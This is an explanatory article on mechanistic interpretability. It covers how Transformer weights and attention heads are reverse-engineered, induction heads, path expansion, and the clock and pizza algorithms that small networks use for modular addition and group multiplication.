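# Reverse-engineering neural networks: how Transformers carry out specific tasks and why abilities can appear suddenly in training

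## What it means to reverse-engineer a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail that a person could follow the calculation. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers, over a hundred million of them in a small language model and hundreds of billions in a large one. Engineers choose the structure of the arithmetic and write a procedure that adjusts the numbers, but nobody writes the method the finished network uses to translate a sentence or add two integers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

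### Weights, activations and training

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. They start out random, change during training, and stay fixed when people use the network. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from each input, so they change with it.

Training adjusts a network to improve a score. In a small example from *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, a text of about 3.3 million characters drawn from a set of 87. At each position, the network gives each of the 87 characters a probability. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the character that actually came next, and the training loss is the average over the training text. Spreading the probability evenly would give a loss of about 4.47. Their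 best network reached 1.077 on text it had not trained on, roughly the loss from giving the right character a probability of one in three every time.

To lower the loss, a program takes a batch of examples and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on that batch. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. Many training runs add weight decay, which also shrinks each weight slightly towards zero at every step, so a weight stays large only if its size keeps helping to reduce the loss.

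A network can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so Karpathy and colleagues kept a tenth of the novel for choosing settings and another tenth, the test examples, for the final measurement. Because the test examples do not affect the weights, a low loss on them is evidence that the network has found some regularity that carries over to new text.

### One sentence through a Transformer

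Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Researchers often study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and it represents each position in the text as a vector of 768 numbers, according to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026). Suppose the model receives the input "Yesterday Barack Obama spoke first, and then Barack" and has to predict what comes next.

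A fixed rule first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Counting each word and the comma as one token gives nine tokens. The model looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector, and adds a second learned vector that marks the token's position, because nothing else in the arithmetic would record word order. These nine vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one layer adds available to later layers unless some layer subtracts it.

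Each layer begins with its attention heads, which move information between positions. At the final "Barack", a head multiplies the vector there by a weight matrix to get a query, a short vector of 64 numbers. It multiplies the vector at each position so far by a second matrix to get a key for that position. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64), gives the position's score. The softmax function turns the nine scores into nine positive fractions that sum to one. The head then uses a third matrix to compute a value vector at every position, averages these vectors using the fractions as weights, converts the result back to 768 numbers with a fourth matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the final "Barack". Elhage and colleagues stress that the first two matrices determine where a head takes information from and the last two determine what it carries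 over, so researchers can study them separately. A head can take information only from its own position and earlier ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

An MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") follows the heads and treats each position separately. It multiplies the 768-entry vector by one matrix to get the inputs of a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries (3,072 here). It passes each neuron's input through a simple curved function that mostly suppresses negative numbers, then multiplies the results by another matrix to get back to 768 entries. Barez and colleagues note that MLP layers often recall facts.

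After twelve layers, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at the last position with a learned vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Each result is a logit, the score for that token as the next one, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Because every part only adds to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out:

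final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The dot product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of its dot products with each term, so the logit for "Obama" splits into 157 contributions: one from the embedding, 144 from heads and 12 from MLP layers. This split leaves out some constants and layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers usually treat as fixed for a given input. Being able to separate contributions this way is much of the reason Transformers are suited to reverse-engineering.

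Elhage and colleagues found that the direct route from embedding to logits tends to store common pairs of words, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". An induction head is a kind of attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever followed it. If "Barack Obama" appeared earlier in the text, an induction head would also promote "Obama" after "Barack", so a correct prediction could come from either route or both. If the earlier "Obama" were replaced with "Smith", the induction head would promote "Smith" while the direct route would still promote "Obama".

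Newer and larger models have the same basic structure. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes its model, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, in the same terms. Designers have since changed details of the attention and MLP layers but kept the running sum.

### The comparison with compiled software

Elhage and colleagues defined mechanistic interpretability by analogy with working backwards from a program's binary, as engineers sometimes have to do. A compiler produces the binary from source code that people can read. The binary is a list of machine instructions without the programmer's comments and usually without variable names. Chris Olah (2022) spelled out the analogy in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the machine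 that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory. Features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, correspond to variables.

Olah uses the analogy mainly to make an argument about scale. GPT-2 small has about 2 × 10^42 possible nine-token inputs, so no one will understand the model by cataloguing what it does with each. Programs also have too many possible inputs to catalogue, but people can understand them because the code is a compact description of behaviour over all inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description, in this case around 120 million numbers. The argument is sound, but it only establishes that a description exists. A human reader would need a much shorter one, and the argument leaves open whether there is one.

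The analogy between a trained network and a compiled binary is imperfect. An engineer studying a binary can guess what a sensible designer wanted, but training keeps whatever lowered the loss. A network also has no original source file, with comments, to check a reconstruction against. It isn't guaranteed to have modules either, because layers and heads are units of the architecture, and nothing in training forces one job into one unit or keeps other jobs out of it. Olah thinks modules are helpful but considers only one thing essential, that activations divide into parts with separate meanings, as memory divides into variables.

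That division is not always easy to find. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations. One proposed explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap.

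### What a finished account must supply

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as specifying a network's computation completely, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode. Many algorithms give the same answers, so a finished account needs an algorithm, a map from its steps to particular parts of the network, and a test that the account could have failed.

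The curve detectors in *Zoom In* come close to meeting all of this on a small scale. They are neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and each responds to curved edges at one orientation. The algorithm is to look at every point along a possible curve for a short piece of curve running in the matching direction, and to count pieces running in the opposing direction as evidence against. The map is a set of five-by-five grids of weights from simpler detectors in earlier layers, and the positive weights trace the shape of the curve. For the test, the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their understanding and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They acknowledged that they couldn't explain many smaller weights and that something else might, in rare cases, also trigger the neurons.

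Researchers disagree about how much of the path from input to output an explanation must cover. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that some want a complete causal chain. Induction heads alone would not meet that standard. Given "ABABA", one would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier text leads it to predict "B". Few researchers have adopted such a strict standard, and most published circuits (connected sets of parts that together carry out an identifiable computation) would count as partial explanations under it.

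Researchers use other methods to answer different questions about networks. A saliency map marks the pixels or words to which an output is most sensitive, but doesn't describe what the network does with them. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether some piece of information can be extracted from them. It can succeed even if the network doesn't use that information. A behavioural test records which outputs follow which inputs, but two networks can pass the same test using different computations. All three methods can suggest where to look. Researchers can also test a probe's finding by altering the activations along the direction it identified and checking whether the network's behaviour changes, which is causal evidence if it does.

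### Where the field came from

Researchers tried to extract algorithms from neural networks decades before the field got its current name. Much of the early work was on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a state forward. In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn (1991) trained such networks to recognise simple artificial languages, then extracted a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them.

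Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked how good such extracted rules were. They observed that a trained network's activations form clusters, and treated each cluster as one state of a hidden automaton. To find the states, they divided every neuron's range into equal intervals, which split the space of activations into boxes, and tracked which box the network was in as it read strings. Finer or coarser intervals could produce different automata from the same network, and several of these might classify every training string correctly, so they needed a rule of thumb to choose among them. This difficulty remains, because more than one algorithm can match a network's behaviour.

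Karpathy and colleagues instead studied individual memory cells in networks trained on ordinary text and code. One cell counted down the length of a line. Another stayed on inside quotation marks. In one example it stayed on for about 230 characters, although the training procedure could not directly pick up dependencies longer than 100 characters.

The modern programme began in 2020, when a group at OpenAI started a series of short articles on InceptionV1 in the online journal Distill. The model has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a team to study one at a time. In the first article, *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in its activations (sometimes to a single neuron). The second was that weights connect features into circuits that people can read. The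 third, which they named universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Their evidence for the first two claims was detailed but came from hand-picked cases. One circuit detected left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways that inhibited each other, then merged the pathways in a later layer. Another detected cars by finding windows above wheels. For universality, they had found curve detectors in four families of vision model and made a few similar observations, but they called this evidence anecdotal. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still classed universality as a hypothesis.

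Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in this period to distinguish circuit analysis from the saliency maps that then dominated work on vision models. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the contrast made less sense once the group turned to language, because language researchers had been using probes and studying individual neurons for years, and some of them complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current meanings of the term, from the narrowest, which requires a causal claim about a network's internals, to the widest, which covers all interpretability research.

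### Why abilities can appear abruptly

A second question is how these mechanisms arise. Training changes the weights in small steps, yet an ability sometimes appears within a short stretch of a long run. According to *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995), Pollack reported such changes in recurrent networks in 1991, calling them "phase transitions in learning" after the physicists' term for changes such as freezing. In the most studied modern case, grokking, a network begins to succeed on test examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

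An abrupt change in a network's behaviour need not mean an abrupt change inside it. The inside can also change while the behaviour stays the same. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) kept training recurrent networks after they had learned their target languages perfectly. The networks' internal states continued to collapse into a more compact set, and it became easier to extract a correct automaton.

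Researchers also use "phase transition" in a different sense when they compare models of different sizes. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) uses it for a jump in accuracy on logical syllogisms between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The comparison is between two separate networks after training, so it doesn't show that either one changed suddenly during training. GPT-2 came in only four sizes, with none between small and medium, so a steady rise in accuracy with size could have produced the same two results.

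## Reading an algorithm from the weights of small Transformers

One way to recover a network's algorithm is to multiply its weight matrices together and read the result, without running the network on any text. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues tried this on language models they had trained with zero, one or two layers and no MLP layers, leaving only an embedding, attention heads and the conversion to logits. Most of these models had 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers, the same as GPT-2 small.

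Leaving out the MLP layers makes the algebra much easier. The remaining operations are almost all multiplication and addition, except for layer normalisation, which the analysis mostly folds into neighbouring weights, and the softmax inside each head. The models also added position information only to the inputs used to compute queries and keys, so none of it entered the residual stream.

### Splitting a head into two matrices

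Software usually computes all of a layer's heads together. It stacks their averaged value vectors, r1 to r12, into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Cutting the matrix into 12 blocks, one per head, gives the same answer as a sum:

layer output = W_O(1) r1 + W_O(2) r2 + … + W_O(12) r12

Heads in the same layer don't use each other's outputs, so a researcher can treat each output as a separate addition to the residual stream.

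Now take a single head. Let x_j be the residual stream vector at position j, and let A_ij be the fraction of its attention that position i gives to position j. If W_V is the matrix that computes values and W_O the one that converts their average back to 768 numbers, the two collapse into one, W_OV = W_O W_V:

output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, collapse in the same way into W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which gives the attention score before the division by 8 and softmax:

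score of j for i = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

W_QK therefore determines where a head attends, and W_OV determines what it copies. These products are better to study than the four original matrices, because rotating the queries and keys together changes their matrices without changing any attention score. Each product has 768 rows and columns but a rank of at most 64, so a head can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream.

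### One layer: a direct path and twelve heads

Let t_j be the token at position j, written as a list of about 50,000 numbers that are all zero except for a one marking the token. W_E is the embedding matrix, and W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. At position i, a model with no layers computes W_U W_E t_i. This depends only on the current token, so the model can at best store bigrams, meaning how likely each token is to follow any given token.

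Adding one layer of heads and multiplying out the product gives

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_ij(h) W_U W_OV(h) W_E t_j

Path expansion gives a sum of 13 terms, one for the direct path and one for each head h, and each term runs from tokens to logits. For each head, W_U W_OV W_E is a table of how much attending to a given token would raise or lower the logit of each output token. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E is a table of attention scores between tokens. Each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

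Elhage and colleagues searched the tables for large entries and combined them into skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "source … current → next". For example, if "keep" appears earlier and the current token is "in", a head may promote "mind". Similarly, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" can lead a head to promote "nes", the next part of "Knesset". Some heads partly specialise in names that the tokeniser splits. " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, but at the start of a paragraph the tokeniser splits the name into "R" and "alph". At "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and promotes "alph".

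A head can't store every skip-trigram separately, which causes errors. Suppose a head promotes "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". The current token affects only how much attention "keep" receives, not what the head copies from it. If full attention to "keep" adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay", then half attention from "in" adds 2 to both. The head therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Two heads could each handle one pattern, or the direct path could push "bay" down after "in", but there are only 12 heads for a very large number of patterns. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the tables, though they didn't measure how much the errors raised the loss.

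They compared understanding the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the meaning of every entry is clear but there are too many to hold in mind. The comparison goes a little too far because of the softmax. A head's attention fractions sum to one, so if another token in the text has a much higher score than "keep", it gets nearly all the attention and the entries for "keep" have almost no effect.

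This also lets a one-layer model do things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Suppose the first token is "left" or "right", the second is "up" or "down", and the third is always "=". The right continuation is "yes" after "left up" and "right down", and "no" after the other two pairs. Neither earlier token favours "yes" by itself, so adding separate contributions from them fails. Two heads can solve the task. The first attends to "right" if it is there and copies nothing; otherwise it attends to the second token, promoting "yes" for "up" and "no" for "down". The second attends to "left" if it is there and copies nothing; otherwise it attends to the second token, promoting "no" for "up" and "yes" for "down". To understand either head, one has to know which tokens occur together in the text.

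### How heads combine across two layers

In a two-layer model, the second-layer heads read a stream to which the first-layer heads have already added. An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways:

- Through its queries (Q-composition), which changes the scores that the current position gives to others.
- Through its keys (K-composition), which changes how well an earlier position matches a query.
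- Through its values (V-composition), which means the later head passes on information that the earlier one had already moved. Two heads that each attend one token back can together bring information from two tokens back.

At each of the two layers, information on its way to the logits can skip the layer or go through one of its 12 heads. This gives 13 × 13 = 169 paths: 1 direct path, 24 through a single head, and 144 through a head in each layer. The two-head paths come from V-composition. Q- and K-composition don't add paths, because they act inside the attention fractions. The attention scores of each second-layer head also expand into 169 terms, because its query and key can each draw on the embedding or any of the 12 first-layer heads.

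To see whether the 144 two-head paths mattered, Elhage and colleagues ran a model repeatedly with its attention fractions fixed at recorded values. In one run they saved every head's output but kept it out of the stream, leaving only the direct path. In the next run they added the saved outputs, which restored the single-head paths but none of the two-head paths. Restoring the two-head paths then reduced the loss only slightly. The single-head paths through the second layer looked the most worth studying.

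They also measured which pairs of heads interact. For K-composition, they multiplied the later head's W_QK by the earlier head's W_OV and divided the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. Only one first-layer head stood out. It attends mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads used its output in their keys. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind this result. The corrected scores still showed this link, but they showed more composition than before. Two of the second-layer heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

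The score is fairly rough. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, tested it on another two-layer attention-only model, in which two previous-token heads are linked to the strongest induction head. The score was high for only one of these two links, and fairly high for many unrelated pairs of heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues propose measuring how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those another head reads from, ignoring how strongly the weights scale each direction. This measure was high for both links and low for every other pair. It also identified links from previous-token heads to induction heads in GPT-2 small, but almost none of the strongest V-composition links it found in that model joined two heads whose functions were already known.

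### The induction head, step by step

The second-layer heads that rely on the previous-token head are called induction heads. In the text A B C A B, the natural continuation is C. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that token to the residual stream, so the position of C is marked "previous token was B". In the second layer, the induction head's query at the final B scores highly against that mark.

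| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Match for the query at position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | previous token was A | no |
| 3 | C | previous token was B | yes |
| 4 | A | previous token was C | no |
| 5 | B | previous token was A | no |

Position 3 gets most of the attention. The token there is C, and the head's W_OV copies it, which raises the logit for C. The head attends directly to the token after the earlier B, so no further step is needed to get from B to C. If the current token hasn't appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds very little to the output.

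In the expanded attention scores, this mechanism is a single K-composition term. The previous-token head at position j attends almost entirely to j − 1, so the term is approximately

t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK(second head) W_OV(first head) W_E) t_(j−1)

It compares the current token with the token before position j. The induction head works if the matrix in brackets gives high values when the two tokens match.

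A one-layer model can't do this, because its key at position 3 depends only on C and the position, not on the B before it. It can still copy C, but only if C was likely to follow B in the training text. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on sequences in which each token's probabilities depend only on the previous token. Models with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads, but single-layer models did not.

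Elhage and colleagues tested their account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such sequences, and they are very unlike the training text. The induction heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current token. This is good evidence for the algorithm, although it doesn't show that matching and copying are all these heads do on ordinary text.

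### Recognising copying and matching in the weights

If this account is right, an induction head's expanded OV matrix should copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own logit, and the matrix in brackets above should match tokens with themselves. These matrices have billions of entries, too many to check by eye, so Elhage and colleagues summarised each one by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which is negative for a flip. For an OV matrix, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

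By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices. The second result could be circular, since the researchers first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition. But the composition score measures only the size of a product, and a large product could just as easily have had mostly negative eigenvalues.

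Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying. For a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (−1, −4) and (2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. They also looked directly at how each token affected its own logit, and the result also suggested copying.

### Deeper models, and models with MLP layers

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard Transformer's weights, but path expansion doesn't work through them. A neuron's response to two inputs together isn't the sum of its responses to each, so no single matrix can represent the layer. Researchers can still work out which tokens feed a first-layer neuron, or which logits a last-layer neuron affects, but this helps only if the neuron has a recognisable meaning, and Elhage and colleagues had found few neurons that did.

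Deeper models are harder to analyze because they have many more paths. With 12 heads per layer, a model of L layers has 13^L paths, or about 23 trillion for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, even without counting its MLP layers. Most of these paths may be negligible, but the evidence that two-head paths hardly matter comes from one two-layer model, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that such paths matter more in larger models.

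Researchers have since read parts of much larger models from their weights. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) computed the expanded OV matrix for the heads of six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B, and looked for 20 relations, such as country to capital. A head counted as implementing a relation if its matrix ranked the right answer near the top for at least 15% of the word pairs. They compared these readings with what the heads of Llama-3.1 8B added to the stream on real prompts. The correlation was 0.85 for capitals but only 0.36 for a word's last letter when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt.

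Removing the identified heads cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads cut it only to 95%. The readings therefore picked out heads that the model needs. They are still partial, because the OV matrix shows what a head would add if it attended to a token, but not when it attends to that token. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), a proposal for more readable attention, goes further and calls the OV side of ordinary heads opaque, because nothing in training makes the entries of a value vector correspond to anything a person could name.

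AI models can now do some of this reading themselves. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small character-level language models, each with four layers and MLPs, but withheld the embeddings and the matrices that produce logits. Claude could analyse the weights in Python but couldn't run the models. In all 15 attempts, its list of copying heads included the one Kundu had identified by measurement. When asked about the training text, it answered "English" every time, though one model had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. Claude could recognise a mechanism from the matrices, but it was guessing about the training data. Kundu was replicating an earlier study, which had reported that GPT-6 Astra answered both questions correctly.

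The attention head may not be the right unit to analyze. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with MLPs into simple pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. In the attention layer they studied most closely, one head looked like a previous-token head. But a single query piece and a single key piece, each spread over several heads, produced most of the attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced that attention in every head that had it. The apparent previous-token head also gave only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and it helped with other tasks, such as finding the last punctuation mark.

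The method of encoding position common in newer models further complicates reading the weights. It rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between tokens, so a head has a different W_QK for every distance. The pieces also describe the model only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal would harm the model, and with a long enough search they found combinations that made its predictions collapse.

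Their method runs the model on text to find the pieces, so it no longer relies on weights alone. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) that this is unavoidable, because a matrix can be split in many ways and the weights don't determine which split matches what the model does on real inputs. They learn the pieces together with features of the activations. In GPT-2 small, their method recovered an induction component without being given its location.

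## Complete accounts of tiny networks: addition on a circle

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining small networks that do only one task. The task they have studied most is modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. Three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so 5 + 4 = 2 when p = 7. There are only p² possible pairs of inputs, so a researcher can run the network on all of them.

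In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add modulo 113. The model takes "a b =" as input and outputs its answer at the equals sign. It has four attention heads, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually grokked, getting nearly all the others right too.

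### Adding numbers by adding angles

If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, with each number a at the angle 2πa/p, then adding two numbers modulo p is the same as adding their angles, because a full turn leads back to the same point. With p = 7, each step is about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7, which add up to about 462.9 degrees. That is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2.

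The numbers can also go round the circle k times instead of once, with a at the angle 2πka/p. This k is the frequency. Writing w for 2πk/p, the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found does the following at each of a few frequencies:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these using two trigonometric identities:
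   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The logit for c is a weighted sum of the last quantity over the frequencies. Step 3 is easy for a network, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store. Step 2 is harder, because it multiplies two quantities that depend on the input. Attention can do some of this multiplication, since a head multiplies each value vector by an attention fraction that also depends on the input.

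A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. For 5 + 4 with p = 7, and equal weights on the frequencies, the scores are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

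With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only about 0.38 higher than the next-best answers, and with p = 113 the margin would be about 0.0015. Other frequencies help because they put different numbers next to the right answer on the circle, so no wrong answer scores well on all of them. Of the 56 distinct frequencies for p = 113, the network relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### Checking the account against the network

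The first evidence came from the weights. The embedding had sizeable components at only six of the 56 frequencies, including the five that later parts of the network used. The matrix from neurons to logits could have had a rank as high as 113, but ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies) reproduced it with an error under 0.55% of its size.

Nanda and colleagues then ran the network on every pair. Along those ten directions, the neurons' activations followed the cosine or sine of w(a+b), which explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. Most individual neurons could also be described fairly well with a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula using only sines and cosines of one frequency, and products of two of them, explained over 85% of the variance.

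The ablations are the strongest evidence. Keeping only the ten directions of neuron activity halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also clearly raised the loss, while keeping only those five cut it by 70%. Both reductions are tiny in absolute terms, because the loss was already about 0.0000002, but they suggest that the parts the account leaves out are mostly noise.

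The account is less complete for the MLP layer. It shows that the neurons' activations contain the cosine of the sum, but fitting a formula to a neuron's output doesn't explain how the neuron produces it. The neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and it isn't obvious how that function would multiply cosines.

### The clock and the pizza

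Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that very similar networks can solve the task differently. They called the algorithm described above the "clock". They trained Transformers to add modulo 59 with constant attention, where a head always gives both numbers the same weight and so can't multiply anything. These networks used a second algorithm, the "pizza".

The pizza starts with the same circles but averages the two points. Their midpoint is

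cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

This is a point inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the summed angle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices. The MLP layer then has to double the angle. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value. The resulting score for c is

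|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor distinguishes the two algorithms. With p = 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2, and a clock gives the right answer the same score in both cases. A pizza at frequency 1 gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall at the centre and a pizza at that frequency can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Other frequencies can compensate. With p = 7, a pizza at frequency 2 gives the right answer to 6 + 3 a score of 0.90.

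Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from the embedding of a constant-attention network. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy fell to 33% with one circle and recovered to 91% with three. They also checked how sensitive each logit was to small changes in the two embeddings. Averaging treats both inputs alike, so the two sensitivities should match. They matched almost exactly in this network, but not in one with ordinary attention.

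To see what determines whether a network uses a pizza or a clock, Zhong and colleagues trained many separate networks with attention somewhere between constant and ordinary. All of them were perfectly accurate. From one network to the next, as attention got closer to ordinary, the method changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock. In wider networks, this change happened at attention closer to ordinary. Some networks may also use a clock at one frequency and a pizza at another.

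McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 is 10. A prime such as 59 has no factors to divide by, but a neuron tuned to one frequency responds to numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, which narrows down the answer. Neurons at other frequencies narrow it down differently, until one candidate stands out. They proved that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of p, and the number in their trained networks grew the same way.

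The clock and the pizza can therefore count as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of detail. The description they share is accurate, but it leaves out that the pizza does poorly on opposite pairs, a fact needed to predict the network's errors.

### Three accounts of the same shuffling network

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them in which every step can be undone. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another group, and combining two of them means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer of neurons on this group and others, and proposed that the clock is a special case of a general method.

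Their method uses representations, which assign each element a matrix so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For modular addition, these are rotation matrices, made of sines and cosines. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network stores matrices for a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each answer c by multiplying the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and taking the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when undoing c puts every card back where it started, which means c is correct.

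The evidence looked strong. In the main network, two representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits, and the embeddings contained almost nothing else. Removing the neuron activity that matched the product matrix of the larger representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks, across seven groups, used this algorithm, although which representations a network used varied with its random starting weights.

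Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that each shuffle's contribution to a neuron's input took only a few values. One type of neuron, for example, tests whether the combined shuffle moves a card from fifth place to first. The first shuffle sends the card from fifth place to some place, and the second shuffle must move it from there to first place. The weights assign the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible places. The second shuffle contributes the number for the place from which it moves a card to first place, and the first shuffle contributes minus the number for the place where it sends the fifth card. If the places match, the two contributions cancel and the neuron's input is zero.

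There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and together they identify any shuffle. The shuffles that make a given move form a kind of subset called a coset. Stander and colleagues showed that counting the cosets that contain both the combined shuffle and a candidate answer produces logits that correlate with the traces. Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication therefore also fitted their account. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers recording whether a shuffle is odd or even.

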